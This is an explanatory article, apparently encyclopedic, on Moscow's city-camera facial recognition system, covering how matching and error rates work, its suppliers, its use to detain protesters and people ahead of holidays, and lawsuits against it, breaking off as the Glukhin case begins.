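# Facial recognition in Moscow's city cameras and its use against protesters and draft evaders

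## How Moscow built the system and how it finds a face, 2017–2020

Moscow's city government runs one of the most extensive surveillance networks in the world, and since 2017 it has been linking its cameras to facial recognition software. The software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for other faces. City officials say the network is a safety measure that helps police find wanted people. Human rights groups in Russia and abroad object that police also use it against people who attend protests or avoid the army, and that Russian law sets no clear limits on such searches.

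### From a face to a list of numbers

The software first detects the faces in a camera's video. It crops each face and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network, a program that engineers adjust using large numbers of examples, then converts the cropped image into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Engineers train the network until two photos of the same person give vectors that are close together and photos of two different people give vectors that are far apart. Yuri Malkov, a developer interviewed for OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), said that photos of famous people are typical training material. (OVD-Info is a Russian human rights group that records political detentions and gives legal aid.) According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression*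 (2024), two of Moscow's suppliers also used gig workers around the world to help train their systems, and the workers did not know what they were helping to build.

The resulting vector is small. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of such software. It recorded a vector of 1,280 bytes, about the size of 200 words of plain text, for a version that the Russian firm NtechLab submitted in June 2021. In August 2026, Gusein Rimikhanov, a technology director at the Moscow metro, told the state news site Vesti that the metro's face payment system also works with one "long-long vector" and that metro staff have no access to the photos (Popov, 2026, *Эксперт рассказал об уровне защищенности биометрической системы в метро Москвы*).

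To compare two faces, the software measures how close their vectors are and gives a similarity score. Each developer picks its own scale, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and a score's meaning can change between software versions. For that reason, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading these scores as probabilities of a match. Some Moscow police files show scores as percentages, and both Malkov and OVD-Info call them a "probability of similarity", but a score of 78% does not mean a 78% chance that the two images show the same person.

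The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports only pairs that score at or above it. In a live search, the system immediately compares passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photos of people police want to find, and sends an alert when a score reaches the threshold. In an archive search, an officer supplies a photo and the software looks for that face in stored video. Police can also take an unknown face from a recording and compare it with a database of passport photos to get a name.

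The threshold matters less when a person checks the results. According to NIST, reviewers investigating a past event go through a list of the most similar faces and need no threshold, while automated uses must keep false alarms rare because people seldom step in. A live search in a metro station falls between the two, because an officer can compare the passenger with the photo, but only after stopping the passenger.

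### False alarms and missed faces

A false alarm happens when the software matches a person who is not on the list with someone who is. A miss happens when a listed person passes and the software raises no alert. NIST measures false alarms as a share of searches for people who are not in the database, and misses as a share of searches for people who are.

A small false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. As an illustration, with round figures that are not measurements of Moscow's system, take 6 million metro passages a day and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000:

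6,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 600 wrong alerts a day.

If 100 people on the watchlist also pass that day and the software recognises 90 of them, police would receive 690 alerts, of which 90, or about 13%, would be correct. Most alerts would be wrong even though the software errs only once in ten thousand passages, because almost nobody in the crowd is on the list. A longer watchlist would produce more false alerts, because each added photo is one more that a passer-by might resemble.

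The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If that cut the false alarm rate in the illustration to 1 in 100,000, wrong alerts would fall to 60 a day, but more of the 100 wanted people would pass unnoticed. March 2020 results for two of Moscow's suppliers show how many more people the software can miss at a higher threshold. The results come from a NIST test in which the software had to match side-on photos with frontal ones, and Paravision, a competitor, reprinted them in its *Performance Assessment* (2020). At a threshold that allowed one false alarm in ten searches, NtechLab's software missed 25.2% of the people it should have found, and that of VisionLabs, another Russian firm, missed 20.3%. At a threshold that allowed one in a hundred, the misses rose to 39.1% and 31.7%. Side-on photos are hard to match, but even the stricter setting would be useless at a metro gate,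 where one false alarm per hundred passages would mean 60,000 a day in the same illustration.

The errors are also uneven across groups. A system normally applies one fixed threshold to everybody, but the software may be worse at telling apart faces in some groups than in others. NIST gives the example of an algorithm whose false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. Part of that gap arose because the test database held more than three times as many East Asian as East European women, so the figure can't be applied to a Moscow watchlist. Still, a single false alarm rate for a whole city does not show which groups are falsely flagged more often.

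### Why test results do not carry over to the street

Both Russian firms have done well in American tests. In NIST's search test with a database of 1.6 million people, NtechLab's 2021 software failed to put the right person first in only 0.11% of searches with frontal police photos, and NIST ranked it twelfth of 329 algorithms. The same software failed in 0.81% of searches with webcam images, 5.7% with images from immigration kiosks and 8.5% with side-on photos, nearly eighty times the rate for frontal police photos. VisionLabs took first place in three categories in September 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*. That was a different and easier test, in which the software only decides whether two photos show the same person.

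These results are old for a fast-moving field. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported that by February 2026 software from QazSmartVision had the lowest miss rate in several search categories. Newer versions from Moscow's suppliers have probably improved too, but a frame from a street camera still differs from a posed photo, however good the algorithm is.

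NIST measured that difference directly in 2017. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* used footage of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, filmed in places such as a concourse, a sports arena and a passenger loading area. NIST tested 36 algorithms from 16 vendors, and even the most accurate recognised people from about 60% to more than 99% of the time, depending on the footage, ID Tech Wire reported. NIST limited the databases to 48,000 people because faces in video are of lower quality, and it warned operators about false alarms in crowds where most people are not on the list, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*.

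The conditions that caused the trouble in 2017 remain. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a paper on a competition in this task, lists blurred, partly hidden and badly lit faces among the continuing problems of surveillance, and concludes that searches in which most passers-by are not on the watchlist still need improvement. Experts told OVD-Info that police are more likely to identify a protester who looked straight into a camera. A camera at a metro gate or the door of an apartment block, which people approach one at a time and face-on, should therefore work much better than one high above a square. No published test gives the error rate of Moscow's system in either place.

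### From 3,000 cameras to 105,000

The network's growth is hard to follow because sources mix the number of cameras whose footage the city collects with the smaller number linked to facial recognition. In May 2017 the mayor's website announced that more than 3,500 cameras had joined the city's central video store, over 1,600 of them at the entrances of residential buildings. That September the city said the whole network had 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them linked to facial recognition. The May figure cannot be the total, so it probably describes a batch of newly connected cameras.

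The first large trial took place during the football World Cup in the summer of 2018. Sergey Chemezov, the head of the state defence corporation Rostec, later said that about 500 cameras had run on NtechLab's FindFace Security and that police had detained about 180 people with its help. His figures covered several cities and included cameras installed specially in stadiums and the metro, so they do not measure Moscow's street network. Rostec also held a stake in NtechLab from that year, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The number of detentions is weak evidence of accuracy without the number of false alarms and of people whom police stopped by mistake.

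The street facial recognition network stayed small for some time after the tournament. In October 2019 the interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, said 3,000 of 160,000 cameras were linked to it. In early 2020 The Moscow Times reported that more than 105,000 cameras had the technology. By official figures, it had spread to most of the network within a single winter. The city had by then spent at least 3.3 billion roubles ($50 million) on hardware, and a small software contract in December 2019 completed the rollout.

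Authorities first used the enlarged system on a mass scale during the pandemic. In early 2020 they used it to check that people under quarantine orders stayed in their homes or hotels, The Moscow Times reported, and court rulings from that year on breaches of the health rules mention the city's video analysis module by name. The linking of cameras began in 2017, and the city signed the last contract of the rollout before the first lockdown. These dates contradict *How Russia is using face recognition to punish dissidents*, a summary of reporting by the magazine *Wired*, which says the system was initially meant for pandemic restrictions. The same summary counts 217,000 cameras, but that figure covers equipment able to read faces and licence plates, so it should not be compared with the 105,000 without that qualification.

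Face masks at first reduced the system's accuracy. Anton Maltsev, a developer of recognition software, told OVD-Info that shop systems known to friends had stopped working when masks appeared, but that developers retrained them within a month or two and got usable, though less accurate, results. Maltsev thought the city's system could probably recognize people wearing ordinary medical masks, especially if they wore them slightly low.

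The Moscow metro had 5,000 working facial recognition cameras in 2020, according to the newspaper *Kommersant*. Officials then set aside a further $12.5 million for cameras at 85 stations, which would also track fast movement and detect loiterers. The Moscow Times' *Moscow To Expand Metro Facial Recognition Network* (2021) reported both figures and a metro spokesman's assurance that the new cameras would not be used to trace particular people. That assurance is difficult to reconcile with the use of a watchlist, which exists to find particular people. In the same month, an unnamed law enforcement official told the state news agency TASS that police had used facial recognition to find regular protesters before rallies.

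### Who runs the system

Moscow's Department of Information Technologies (DIT) operates the camera network. Footage goes to the Unified Data Storage and Processing Center (ECHD). DIT also runs the center and orders its equipment and software. Police search the footage with PARSIV, a video analysis module within the ECHD. In 2019, Moscow's police headquarters reported that officers were actively using version 2.0, which it said made archive searches faster and let them identify people through cameras at the entrances of residential buildings.

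According to a Moscow City Court ruling that OVD-Info quotes, officers with access to the ECHD use its video analytics to look for people on the federal wanted list, people whom a court has banned from mass events, and people under administrative supervision, a form of police control. The court said police supply a photo, the ECHD's algorithm compares it with images from the cameras, and an officer establishes who the person is. By this account, DIT receives no names and so identifies nobody. The later dispute over whether the city processes biometric data depended partly on that description.

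It has not always been followed in practice. In at least one protest case, an officer of the police Center for Combating Extremism testified that DIT had sent footage with a ready list of potential participants. OVD-Info could not establish whether the police or DIT had initiated this. If the testimony is accurate, DIT did more than run comparisons on request.

DIT cites the access rules in its defence. Officers may enter the system only from their workplaces and through personal accounts, they sign a non-disclosure undertaking, and the system logs each viewing or copying of footage. According to DIT's website, footage from entrances and courtyards is kept for five days and footage from places where crowds gather for thirty. The 2015 access rules allow a further thirty days for footage that someone has asked to reserve. But access extends to regional leaders and the people they authorise,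 federal and city bodies, and other organisations acting within their remit, and OVD-Info found no clear statement of the circumstances in which they may view footage.

Logging did not stop people from selling searches. In the summer of 2020 a Moscow resident, Anna Kuznetsova, paid a seller on the darknet to search for her own face. The report she received listed the addresses where 79 city cameras had filmed her over the previous month. Two police officers later pleaded guilty. The case showed publicly that an archive search can use one face to reconstruct a month of a private person's movements.

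The metro has its own video analysis system with facial recognition, Sfera ("Sphere"). Cameras photograph passengers as they go through the gates, and an algorithm compares each face with a database of pictures. Police arrive within seconds or minutes of the algorithm flagging someone, according to 29 people stopped this way whom Reuters interviewed for its 2023 investigation. The metro also runs Face Pay, a voluntary service that lets passengers use their face as a ticket.

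### The suppliers and their chips

In *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech*, Reuters journalist Lena Masri identified four suppliers from contracts that appeared on Russia's state tender website in 2022.

| Company | Product in Moscow's system | Background |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| NtechLab | FindFace | Russian; Rostec a part-owner from 2018 |
| VisionLabs | Luna Platform | Owned by MTS, Russia's largest mobile operator; headquartered in the Netherlands |
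| Tevian | FaceSDK | Russian; founded by staff of Moscow State University |
| Synesis | Kipod | Belarusian; under US, EU and British sanctions |

NtechLab first became widely known in 2016, before the city linked its first large group of cameras. It was known for FindFace, a service that let any user photograph a stranger and look for that person's profile on VKontakte, the largest Russian social network.

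It is unclear which firm's software does what, partly because the firms and the city give conflicting accounts. Anton Nazarkin, a VisionLabs executive, told Masri that the company's algorithm had been part of Moscow's system since the World Cup, through an intermediary he would not name. He said the only use he knew of in the metro was Face Pay. But Moscow's transport department said in December 2022 that Sfera uses VisionLabs technology. In 2021 the city's website listed NtechLab, Tevian and VisionLabs as suppliers to the metro, but NtechLab said the metro had stopped using its product as of 2022. For the rest of the city, NtechLab cited a non-disclosure agreement and added that customers manage the software independently. Tevian did not reply to Reuters.

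American chips made the matching faster. NtechLab and VisionLabs both used Nvidia graphics processors, according to Nvidia's website, and Nazarkin called these the "industry standard" for training recognition software. Synesis tested Intel technology in 2019 and used Intel processors to improve Kipod "for law enforcement", according to an Intel document. Reuters found no suggestion that either American company had breached sanctions, and the Russian and Belarusian firms began using the technology before the 2022 export restrictions.

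Nvidia replied that it had stopped sales to Russia in March 2022, that its brief engagement with the two Russian firms had ended before February of that year, and that it could not track every later use of its products. Intel said that it had sold in Russia through distributors bound by US export rules and had suspended all shipments to Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. But customs records show that at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products reached Russia through third parties between April and October 2022, and that at least $457 million in Intel products arrived in the same months. Nvidia promised to drop any customer it found breaking the law, and Intel said it was looking into the reports. The records cover all of Russia and do not show whether any of those chips ended up in Moscow's system.

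### Where the comparison photos come from

Police identify a person on camera by matching the footage to a photo that the state already holds. Protest case files reviewed by OVD-Info contain photos from current and invalid passports and from social cards, which give Moscow residents access to benefits and transport discounts. Some detainees also reported that police had used pictures from their social network pages. The files and rulings mention several police databases. "Russian Passport" holds data on invalid passports. Sledopyt-M ("Pathfinder") supplied the photo in at least one student's case. The integrated regional and federal databases, known as IBD-R and IBD-F, combine passport details with addresses and records of past prosecutions.

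Photos taken at police stations are a less certain source. Officers have photographed detained protesters since at least 2012, often by pressuring them and without legal grounds. Alexey Shlyapuzhnikov, a security specialist at Transparency International, told OVD-Info that such pictures feed two search modules, one that searches passport photos and another that also searches social networks. OVD-Info found no documented case of a match with a station photo. Of 164 people who contacted it after a Moscow protest in April 2021, only 16 had been photographed this way during an earlier detention, so the police must have had other pictures of most of them. Egor Burkov, a developer of recognition algorithms, thought the database probably consisted mainly of passport photos. He considered social networks too laborious to search on a large scale, since even the right account may contain pictures of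 other people.

Police can also narrow the search first. Maltsev said phone billing data could reduce the comparison from Moscow's millions of residents to the tens of thousands who were near a given place at the time. Other experts mentioned transport cards, which show who passed through a particular station. Fewer candidates produce fewer chance resemblances, so such a search could identify people in a protest crowd far more reliably than the same software running against the whole city.

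## How police used it against protesters, 2018–2022

Moscow police first used the enlarged camera network against protesters on a large scale in 2021, during rallies for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Authorities arrested Navalny on 17 January when he returned from Germany, where he had been recovering from a poisoning. Supporters rallied across Russia on 23 and 31 January and 2 February. Moscow had banned rallies since March 2020 because of the pandemic, so officials called all of these illegal.

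Police detained more than 11,000 people in over 125 cities during the protests of early 2021, according to the lowest estimates in OVD-Info's *The crackdown on peaceful protests in January — February 2021 in Russia* (2021). In eleven days, Moscow's courts imposed 942 short jail terms under Article 20.2 of the Code of Administrative Offences, which punishes breaches of the rules on public assemblies, compared with about 280 from 2004 to 2019.

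### Detentions a week after the rally

Some people left the 23 January rally freely, but police came for them a week later. On 31 January an officer went to the home of Georgy Malets's parents to look for Malets, a photographer who had covered the first rally and was already on his way to the second. Malets told Current Time's *Moscow's Surveillance Cameras* (2021) that five or six officers met him at the foot of a metro escalator. Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021) reports that he then spent four hours answering questions as a witness in a criminal case and missed the rally. The same weekend police detained the historian Kamil Galeyev at home, and he was jailed for ten days. His lawyer told CoinDesk that street cameras had filmed Galeyev on 23 January and that police had identified him from passport and social network photos.

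Much of the evidence that police used facial recognition came from what officers told the people they stopped. Police told the literary critic Mikhail Schulmann that the metro's "face control" had picked him out. But *Fears raised over facial recognition use at Moscow protests* (Bacchi, 2021) reports that his lawyer also said Schulmann and his wife had first approached the officers to ask about closed stations, so it is unclear whether the system flagged him before or after they spoke. Coda Story noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the use of facial recognition at the protests.

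A police report from 2 February, quoted by OVD-Info, provides firmer evidence. Officers detained Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, at Krylatskoye metro station over the 23 January rally. They wrote that a "Face Control" system on a ticket gate had identified him as someone under monitoring for breaking the protest rules. The system was searching live, and its watchlist included a man whose only stated offence was attending a rally.

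Before 2021, Russian police were already detaining people days, weeks or months after a protest for having taken part, which OVD-Info calls after-the-fact detention. The group counted 219 cases across Russia in 2018, usually one or two per event. Police had mostly targeted journalists, public figures and prominent activists whom officers knew by sight. In 2020, police in the Khabarovsk region detained 121 people this way during protests over the governor's arrest, almost twice as many as at the protests themselves. In 2021, Moscow police began to find large numbers of people they did not already know.

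### The rally of 21 April 2021

About 6,000 people attended the next large rally for Navalny in Moscow, by the official count, and police detained only 48 of them, compared with more than 800 people in St Petersburg, according to Meduza's *Russian police arrest more than 100 people* (2021). A source close to the government told Meduza that the Kremlin had recommended minimal force, and another said that presidential advisers did not want arrests to displace coverage of Vladimir Putin's annual speech that day. Dmitry Piskunov, a lawyer at OVD-Info, thought police might have held back because jails had been overcrowded that winter. A source close to the anti-extremism police said in Meduza's *Hard knocks* (2021) that police would identify the most active participants on camera and fine them.

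The visits began within days. Officers woke Artem Pugachev, a student, in his dormitory on 25 April, and a court later jailed him for ten days for a repeat offence. Police detained Alexander Agadzhanyan, a professor, on his way home from work and kept him at the station overnight despite his asthma. They took one person out of a school lesson. A climbing instructor went to meet a man who had phoned about lessons for his child and found plainclothes officers waiting. OVD-Info at first recorded 58 such detentions in Moscow in the week after the rally, and later raised the count to more than a hundred.

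City cameras may have helped police locate people as well as identify them. The case files of two Moscow protesters contained video from the entrances of their apartment blocks. OVD-Info also suspects that police used the cameras to track people's movements, because officers found some of them on station platforms, in cafes and in rented flats. This is an inference, since police could also have learned where they were from phones or neighbours.

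Police have a year to bring a charge under Article 20.2, and they were still writing reports on the winter rallies on 25 November. The opposition politician Leonid Gozman said in RFE/RL's *Russia Unveils A New Tactic To Deter Dissent* (2021) that police used to detain 2 or 3% of a crowd and the rest went home relieved, but now everyone who had marched could expect a visit from the police. Police had detained Gozman five days after a rally.

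Police also summoned at least seven reporters who had covered the April protests. A facial recognition match can show that someone was at a rally, but not whether they came to protest or to report. Police showed Aleksei Korostelyov, of the independent channel Dozhd, a clip of a young man in a black hoodie. Korostelyov said the man was someone else, and Dozhd had shown Korostelyov on air that day in a yellow press vest. An inspector replied that anyone could buy such a vest, according to Current Time's *Using Moscow's Surveillance Cameras To Detain Journalists* (2021). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, suggested that people with fake press cards might have prompted the checks.

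Natalia Zviagina, the head of Amnesty International's Moscow office, said in that April's statement, *Russia: Police target peaceful protesters*, that police had never before been able to cast their net so widely. Amnesty repeated its call for a ban on using facial recognition to identify people. It treated the software's role in the journalists' cases as established, but the public evidence was weaker. Korostelyov saw camera footage, while a colleague of another reporter, Alexander Rogoza, wrote only that Rogoza had "apparently" ended up on camera.

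### What OVD-Info counted

OVD-Info based its January 2022 study on case files, court rulings and the accounts of people who had asked it for help. It recorded at least 454 after-the-fact detentions in 2021. Of these, 363 followed the April rally, and the other 91 followed the January rallies and two gatherings on Moscow's Pushkin Square in September.

These figures cover 17 cities and do not count face matches. OVD-Info attributed the rise both to facial recognition and to police monitoring of social networks, where someone who posted about a rally could be treated as its organiser. However, OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) gives at least 595 known uses of facial recognition against dissenters, which is exactly the sum of the 454 detentions of 2021 and the 141 preventive detentions that the group recorded in 2022. The total therefore probably includes some people whom police found by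 other means.

The study has more detail on 164 people, 136 of them in Moscow, who contacted OVD-Info after the April rally and said that police or a court had cited photos or video of them. Police charged 99 under Article 20.2, mostly under a part that carries no jail term, and released 33, about one in five, without a report. In some cases the station could not play the video or officers could not tell whether it showed the person they had detained, so the share released is not an error rate. People who believe police have the wrong person may also be more likely to seek legal help.

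Some identifications were seriously in doubt. Police took one man off a train based on four videos that did not clearly show him, and released him after he and a lawyer wrote a statement. Others avoided charges only because a lawyer proved they had been elsewhere. Police detained the activist Sergei Abanichev at a metro station after the January rallies, although he said he had spent 23 January outside the city.

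The clearest reports of wrongful matches come from ordinary policing. Human Rights Watch's *Russia: Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* (2021) describes two. Sergey Mezhuyev told the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda in October 2020 that metro police had searched and fingerprinted him after the system matched him with a wanted man. He said they admitted the mistake but warned that his troubles would continue until they found the right person. The watchlist image was a rough composite sketch, which gives the software far less detail than a photo. In November, a security officer at a shopping centre told Anton Leushin that facial recognition had identified him as a thief. Police questioned Leushin for six hours and threatened him with eight years in prison before he proved an alibi. A shopping centre may run its own cameras, so his case is weaker evidence about the city's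 system. Both reports rest on the men's own accounts.

### From a camera to a courtroom

In one case, police used a facial recognition match to charge Dmitry Ivanov, who ran the Telegram channel "Protest MSU". A camera filmed Ivanov in a medical mask, and police used PARSIV, the city's video analysis module, to compare the footage with a photo of him. The software gave a similarity score of 77.87%. Police wrote in the file that PARSIV had established Ivanov's presence at the rally of 23 January. On 2 March an officer drew up a report charging him with obstructing traffic during a public event. The report included the score and the name of the algorithm.

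Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer at Roskomsvoboda, told OVD-Info that no rule sets how closely a face must match before police can act against someone.

In court, such evidence is usually a "photo table", with a still from a camera next to a picture from an identity document. Sometimes there is only the still, with a face circled in pen. Pugachev first saw the video of himself at the hearing. A court assistant played a disk showing people streaming down a street, and the picture froze when he turned towards the camera.

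Judges seldom have to consider facial recognition, because police seldom mention it. OVD-Info found only six first-instance rulings under Article 20.2 in 2021 that referred to it, and in four of those the defence had brought it up. Courts publish their rulings late and incompletely, so the actual number may be higher. In most case files, police attribute the identification to unspecified "investigative activities", or an officer writes that he "identified" someone in the footage. OVD-Info thinks police avoid the subject because the law on personal data has no clear provision for scanning faces to punish an administrative offence. That is plausible, but no official has confirmed it.

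The case papers still contain indirect signs of facial recognition. Some images carry a similarity score, and OVD-Info found PARSIV named in seven more protest rulings. In other cases, police testified that the city's technology department, DIT, had established that a person was at the event. A similarity score is the strongest of these signs because it comes from comparison software. A passport photo beside a still is weaker evidence, since an officer could have matched them by eye.

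Police occasionally lost cases when they did not explain how they had identified a protester. A judge at Moscow's Perovsky District Court returned one case because the papers did not explain how the person in the video had been identified. The judge could see only people walking along a pavement. A judge also dismissed the charge against the gastroenterologist Aleksei Golovenko, unconvinced by a 15-second clip of him walking down a street. Among cases from January to July 2021 that showed signs of facial recognition, OVD-Info found ten that courts had returned to police and six that they had closed. One judge in Zelenograd closed all six on the same day, so they are weak evidence of what other judges thought.

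Reuters later reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, police had used DIT footage to identify people. According to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, several files mention a facial recognition algorithm directly, and some describe a comparison with passport photos. People appealed against 153 of the guilty rulings, and about 90% of those appeals failed.

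### Stopping people before a protest

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police used preventive detention much more often, holding people briefly, usually without charge, to keep them away from upcoming protests. In 2022, police used facial recognition to detain at least 141 people this way, according to OVD-Info. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that the detentions clustered on public holidays. Police detained 37 people on Victory Day (9 May), 43 on Russia Day (12 June) and 41 on Flag Day (22 August). They detained another nine on 22 September, the day after Putin announced a partial mobilisation.

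Of the 29 detained metro passengers Masri interviewed, 28 said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera, the metro's system. Police held the passengers for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. Seven said officers told them the aim was to stop them from protesting. At least 12 signed a paper before their release, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. Most had joined anti-government protests before, but when they were detained, some were on their way to work, one was taking his family to the theatre, and another was taking her mother to a doctor.

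One of the 29, the architect Luba Krutenko, had two earlier protest arrests. On 9 May police stopped her just after she entered a metro station and held her for about three hours. An officer told her that an anti-war protest was planned in the centre and that she was on a list of people to keep away from it. She later left Russia. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone with a peace poster, was on his way to a protest in May when police detained him. They released him, then detained him again on his way home. He spent seven hours with police that day, and they detained him again in June, August and September. In September he spent a night in handcuffs, and he says officers used a stun gun on him. After that, he also decided to leave Russia.

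The detentions on Russia Day are among the best documented. Some of the 43 people detained were told of an alert for their detention, and police released them by the evening without charge, according to The Moscow Times' *Dozens Detained Using Moscow's Facial Recognition Tech on Russia Day* (2022). Others were told they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* reported. The science journalist Asya Kazantseva, who was pregnant, said police made her sign a statement that people with records of minor offences should not use the metro on Russia Day, though no such rule is known to exist.

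Pyotr Ivanov, a reporter for the independent outlet SOTA, was another of the 43. He was passing through Moscow on his way home to St Petersburg. He told the International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom group, that he had no criminal record and had not joined any recent protest, and that the officers did not know why they were holding him. SOTA concluded that the system had used a picture from a post on its Telegram channel. The post announced that police had released Ivanov and a colleague, who had been detained while covering an anti-war demonstration, according to IPI's *Russia: Facial recognition software used to target journalists* (2022).

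Other detainees' accounts also suggest that police used images other than passport photos. Sergei Pinchuk, a courier, told Masri that police had a handheld device with about ten pictures of him, apparently from metro cameras on different dates. A protester named Zhivtsova said the system had matched her with a photo police took after an earlier detention, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). A year earlier, OVD-Info had found no documented match of that kind. Police usually released such detainees without charge, but they charged Zhivtsova with "discrediting" the army over a "no to war" tattoo on her palm.

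Police appear to have used facial recognition for preventive detention as early as January 2021, although Daria Korolenko, a lawyer at OVD-Info, later called it "a new practice". Malets missed a rally that month because police stopped him on his way there. The rapper Samariddin Radzhabov also reported being detained in the metro before the same rally and then released. The law enforcement official who told TASS about finding regular protesters before rallies was also speaking of 31 January.

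Malets's case is mixed, however, because police had a past event to ask him about, although detaining him also kept him from the next rally. Officers told him they had found him in footage from 23 January, and he overheard them discussing a search for anyone who had been near that day's rally. In 2022 police often had no such reason and detained people on public holidays whether or not anyone had planned a protest. The method was at least a year old by then, but its scale was new, as was its use on fixed dates against people who faced no new accusation.

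City officials describe the system as a tool against crime. In December 2020, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, credited video surveillance with helping to make the city safer than many others. Andrei Kichigin, the metro's head of security, said in Moscow Transport's *900 suspects detained with the help of Moscow Metro's face recognition system* (2021) that the cameras had led to the detention of about 900 suspects in six months, and that the system searched only for people listed as wanted in police databases. That limit depends on whom police list, and in some of the 2022 cases, according to OVD-Info, police admitted listing people because of an earlier prosecution over a protest or for "discrediting" the army.

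## Court challenges and sanctions, 2019–2023

Alena Popova, a lawyer and women's rights activist, sued the Moscow city government over facial recognition in October 2019, before most of its cameras had the software. Her complaint stemmed from a 2018 picket she held over sexual harassment at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Police detained her on the spot and a court fined her 20,000 roubles, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Belsat's *Russian court refuses to ban facial recognition system in Moscow* reported that the court had examined surveillance footage showing her face enlarged 32 times.

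Popova argued that the video of her picket had gone through facial recognition. The enlarged image is weak evidence of that, because a picture can be enlarged without being compared with any other, and police already had her in custody, so they did not need software to find her. A representative of DIT, the city's technology department, told the court that she had been identified from a passport or other document. Popova also objected to the system itself, saying that even if it had played no part in 2018, it invaded her privacy and could expose her to harassment later.

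Popova cited the personal data law, which requires written consent for processing biometric data, and the constitutional right to privacy. When she asked DIT's representative to quote the article on privacy, he replied, "Let's do without the Constitution." The Interior Ministry's representative said that Popova had misunderstood what biometric data were and had given no example of a violated right. He also confirmed that police send images to DIT for recognition.

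Moscow's Savelovsky District Court rejected the suit that November. Amnesty International's *Intrusive facial recognition technology must not be used to crackdown* (2020) says the court "refused to examine" her claims, although Belsat describes a hearing at which both agencies answered them. Amnesty also said all available evidence suggested that the system was mainly intended for use at public assemblies. That was a strong claim to make a year before the mass identifications of 2021, and the authorities' own figures suggest it was also used for ordinary policing. In July 2021 alone, they said, the system in the metro identified 221 people from a list of wanted criminal suspects.

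### The rally of 29 September 2019

Popova's second suit, which she brought in January 2020 with the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, had a firmer factual basis. On 29 September 2019 both had joined at least 20,000 people at a city-authorised rally for protesters prosecuted that summer. Popova and Milov said everyone who attended had to walk through metal detectors fitted with cameras at eye level, which is a good position for facial recognition. Shortly before the rally, the city had announced that it planned to use the software at large gatherings.

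The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kirill Koroteyev of the human rights network Agora, said a DIT representative had confirmed at a January hearing that facial recognition was used at the rally, according to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged*. The court dismissed the complaint in March and held that the city had acted legally.

In July 2020 Popova and Milov applied to the European Court of Human Rights, alleging breaches of their rights to privacy and assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights, and discrimination based on political views. They said the rally was the first mass event in Russia at which the authorities had scanned everyone instead of looking for particular people. Meduza's *Claim filed against Russia at European Court of Human Rights* reported that the application also argued that police had no information that the rally would turn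 violent. DIT had told the Moscow court that nobody had used the data against any participant. Koroteyev answered that the complaint concerned the scanning itself.

No ruling on the application appears to have been reported. The Court's first judgment on facial recognition came in another Russian case, in which police were looking for one man.

### Consent and the city's defence

In these disputes, DIT argued that its footage was not personal data because the city collects and stores it without names and the police identify the people in it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Moscow courts had accepted this argument.

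The argument is accurate about the separate roles of DIT and the police in a search, but it leaves out how those roles combine. DIT may never see the name that goes with a photo, but the police need its comparison to link that name to sightings. The argument is even harder to reconcile with one officer's account that DIT sent police a ready list of potential protesters.

The city's position is also hard to reconcile with the legal definition of biometric data. Russian law, as summarized in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), defines such data as information about a person's physical characteristics that can be used to identify that person. A face vector fits that definition regardless of who holds it. Council of Europe guidelines from 2021, which the judgment quotes, similarly treat an ordinary image as biometric data once someone processes it by technical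 means that allow unique identification.

The city could have made a stronger argument from the exceptions to the consent rule. The same law waives consent for purposes including the administration of justice, transport security and "operational-search activities", the Russian term for police detective work. A judge could therefore have agreed with Popova that DIT processed biometric data and still ruled against her. But the city would then have had to say which exception covered 20,000 people at an authorised rally.

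In April 2020, after both suits had failed, parliament passed a law on artificial intelligence experiments that exempted Moscow from most restrictions on personal data while it tested new technology. Koroteyev said the law made the city's authorities feel they could do whatever they wanted.

A third case challenged the claim of anonymity in a different way. In September 2020 the Roskomsvoboda activist who had bought a month's record of her own movements on the darknet sued the Moscow government. Her purchase showed that a photo could be used to identify someone in the "anonymous" footage, even by people who were not investigating a crime. Roskomsvoboda has documented several other leaks from the system.

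Her lawyers also argued that the city had broken its own storage rules, which they said limited storage to two to five days. But DIT's website allows thirty days for places where crowds gather, so keeping a sighting for a month broke the rules only if it came from a camera at an entrance or in a courtyard. Human Rights Watch described the trial a year later without reporting a verdict.

### Glukhin's arrest

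On 12 August 2019 police arrested Konstantin Kotov, an activist they accused of repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov holding a banner that said Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police did not stop Glukhin that day.

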